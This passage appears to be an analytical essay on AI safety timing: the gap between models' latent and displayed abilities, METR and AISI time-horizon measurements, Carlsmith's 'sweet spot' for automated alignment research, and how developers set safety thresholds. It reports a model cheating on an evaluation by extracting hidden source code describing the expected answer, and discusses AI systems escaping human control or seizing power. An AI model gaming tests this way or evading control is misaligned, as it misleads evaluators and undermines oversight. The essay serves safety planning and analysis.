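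*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page tracking new models, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its 2026 task suite. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the limit on tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Better elicitation can therefore make a test too easy to measure how much further a model could go, at the point when testers most want to know.

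Cheating makes the displayed horizon uncertain. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success may overstate the model's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it if the model could have done the task honestly.

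In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks needing judgement than at coding.

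Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that the tasks AI completes are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR acknowledges part of the problem. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and its agents do much worse when people judge their output as a whole.

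If Naam is right, the effect on the useful period depends on how messy the dangerous tasks are. Suppose the real-world horizon is a quarter of the benchmark horizon. Models then become useful on real projects two doublings later, which is eight months at T = 4. If dangerous tasks are as messy as real projects, dangerous capabilities are delayed by the same amount and the useful period keeps its length. If an attacker needs only clean tasks with quick feedback, such as finding a fault in a program, dangerous capabilities aren't delayed and the useful period shrinks by eight months.

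### A constant, growing or closing gap

If models' actual capability exceeds their displayed capability by a constant factor G, both grow at the same rate. A forecaster who extends the displayed trend to a dangerous level will predict a date that is T · log₂(G) months too late, where T is the doubling time in months. One good measurement of G would be enough to correct the forecast.

A growing gap is harder to correct for, because latent ability grows faster than anyone can see. If the displayed horizon doubles every T months and the gap doubles every S months, the latent horizon doubles every

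1 / (1/T + 1/S) months.

With T = 4 and S = 12, the latent horizon doubles every three months. If there is no gap today and the dangerous level is six doublings away, latent ability reaches it in 18 months and displayed ability in 24. The gap could grow like this if models kept improving while the people who demonstrate and grade their work did not.

A gap that closes gradually makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose the latent horizon doubles every seven months, but better elicitation makes the displayed horizon double every four. An eightfold gap would then close in 28 months, during which the displayed horizon doubles seven times and the latent horizon four times. After that, the displayed horizon can't grow faster than the latent one, so the trend should slow.

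*METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted a slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Its argument is about spending, but the same pattern would also be expected if RL had mainly been closing a gap. METR's November update showed no clear slowdown. Even if growth slows later, that won't prove that RL was only eliciting existing abilities, because a method that builds new ones can also run into compute limits.

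A gap that closes suddenly looks like a jump in ability. Suppose the displayed horizon is 4 hours and doubles every four months, the latent horizon is 8 times longer, and a developer has promised extra protections at 16 hours. A new training method then closes the gap, and the next test shows 32 hours. This looks like a year of progress in one release. But the latent horizon had reached 16 hours four months before the displayed horizon reached 4, so people discovered the ability well after it had passed the developer's threshold.

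OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 is a disputed example. The model had learned through RL to reason at length before answering, and its release coincided with a rise in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. One explanation is that earlier models could already reason this way but rarely did, and RL made them do it reliably. The studies in which base models caught up with their RL-trained versions over many attempts support this. Another explanation is that RL taught the model to combine steps in ways it couldn't before, as it did in some of the experiments on composing skills. The new model also used more computing on each answer, which may account for part of the rise.

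Growth after o1-preview suggests that the sudden closure of a gap was only part of the reason progress sped up. If it had been the only reason, growth should have returned to its old rate from a higher starting point. AISI recalculated METR's trend at 80% success using only models from o1-preview onward, which leaves out the jump to o1-preview. The doubling time was still 4.2 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original series from 2019 to 2025. Either developers kept closing the gap with each new model, or RL and other improvements were also building new ability.

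One could test the first explanation by giving an older base model a small amount of the new training. A large improvement would suggest that the model already had much of the ability, but wouldn't prove it, since the training might have taught the ability instead. Qu's small Gemma model learned a general method from a handful of rare successes.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The useful period in the timing model resembles the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In this sweet spot, AI systems do a great deal of high-quality safety work but can't cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. The milestone he cares about most is an AI that safely does alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at least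 as well as the best human experts.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humanity could also do top-level alignment research, because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself to make sure its successors shared its goals. He infers that somebody would probably have an AI able to do this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

But this ordering describes what AI systems can do, and people benefit only from the research they can elicit. In the timing model, Carlsmith's expectation means that D is greater than U. A gap of 16 would still use up the whole period if D/U were 16. He treats failure to elicit this research as a serious possibility, even for models that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples to learn from, and developers may not do the tedious work of adapting a model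 to it.

He worries most about evaluation, because it is hard to train a model to do work that nobody can judge. Experiments on AI systems are comparatively easy to check. He is less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, such as judging an overall safety plan, where people can only think and argue about the answer. METR's November update fits this concern. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

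Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to improve how people evaluate the rest of the research. For example, AI researchers could run large numbers of experiments on whether non-experts can reach the right answer by listening to two AIs debate it. In the timing model, this reduces the gap on safety research. Cutting that gap from 16 to 4 would lengthen the useful period from zero to eight months, as long as the same methods didn't also make dangerous abilities easier to use.

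In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader suggests that a million fast AIs with Stalin's abilities would be better at seizing power than at alignment research. That would make D smaller than U. If D were half of U, danger would come four months before usefulness even with no gap. Carlsmith accepts that the reader may be right for some range of ability, but that isn't the case he mainly has in mind.

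The same reader notes that people will restrict the AIs they use for research, whereas an AI that escaped human control would not have those restrictions. Carlsmith agrees that this would give the escaped AI an advantage, although it would first have to escape. The restrictions would have the same effect as a larger gap because they reduce what people get from a model without reducing what it could do on its own.

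Another commenter argues that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, because it has clearer measures of success and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. Carlsmith thinks this is very possible. If so, AI could speed up its own development before it can help much with safety, and T would shrink.

This may have begun. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), describes a METR investigation of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research, with only moderate confidence. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, T would fall from four months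 to two, and a useful period of eight months would shrink to four. AI could also do more safety work in each of those months, but people would have half as long to make the decisions that need them.

The investigation included models that Anthropic had not released. People who see only public models therefore get even less warning than the elicitation gap implies. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the public sees the model's displayed ability three months late. This delay adds to the time between when models gain an ability and when they display it.

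In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (April 2025), Carlsmith describes the broader problem as keeping the most powerful AI yet built below the level of ability that people know how to make safe. He warns that useful AI could arrive too late in a period of very fast progress for anyone to do enough with it, so he thinks slowing development would remain very valuable even if alignment research could be automated. He also considers getting research out of AIs that are actively working against their developers, but says the idea should scare us and that we should first look for another plan.

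### How developers' thresholds allow for the gap

A developer that promises extra protections at a certain level of ability can allow for missed ability by acting before its tests show that level. The timing model gives a rough size for this safety margin. Suppose the developer tests every I months and needs P months to put protections in place. Its model may cross the line just after a test, so the displayed horizon could grow by a factor of 2^((I+P)/T) before the protections are ready. Multiplying by the gap gives

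margin = G · 2^((I+P)/T).

With a gap of 2, tests every three months, three months of preparation and T = 4, the margin is about 5.7. If the model becomes dangerous at 128 hours, the developer should act when it reaches about 23 hours in tests. Faster progress reduces the warning any fixed margin provides, so if T falls to 2, the margin rises to 16 and the developer should act at 8 hours, the level at which AI first became useful in the earlier example.

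Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, measured its margin in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with gains in how efficiently developers use it. The policy aimed to give warning of dangerous abilities at least a factor of six in effective compute before a model reached them. It required new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between tests, which left a factor of only 1.5 for ability that the tests had missed. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but any developer with a fixed margin has to divide it similarly.

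Repeated testing helps because it lets developers measure current methods instead of forecasting future ones. Redwood Research recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones, and testing again whenever training methods or scaffolding improve. The model itself may also change, and tests of an earlier version can miss what a later one can do. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had finished before.

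More thorough tests can also change estimates quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up its research by at least 1.5 times. About six weeks later, a longer investigation by METR put the figure at around two. Ajeya Cotra of METR read Anthropic's policy as implying that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This is her own reading, and METR's earlier evaluation of the model had not tried to check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold. But it shows how a company could cross one of its own thresholds before anyone agreed that it had.

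When tests are inconclusive, a developer can classify a model as dangerous because it can't show that the model is safe. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. In the example above, the developer has to act at 23 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Waiting for a clear result would use up much of the margin. The drawback of acting early is that some models will get protections they don't need, which may slow down legitimate users, including safety researchers.

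None of these measures works well for published weights, because the developer's margin at release would have to cover every later improvement in methods for as long as anyone uses the model. If outsiders doubled what the weights could do every year for five years, those improvements alone would require a 32-fold margin.
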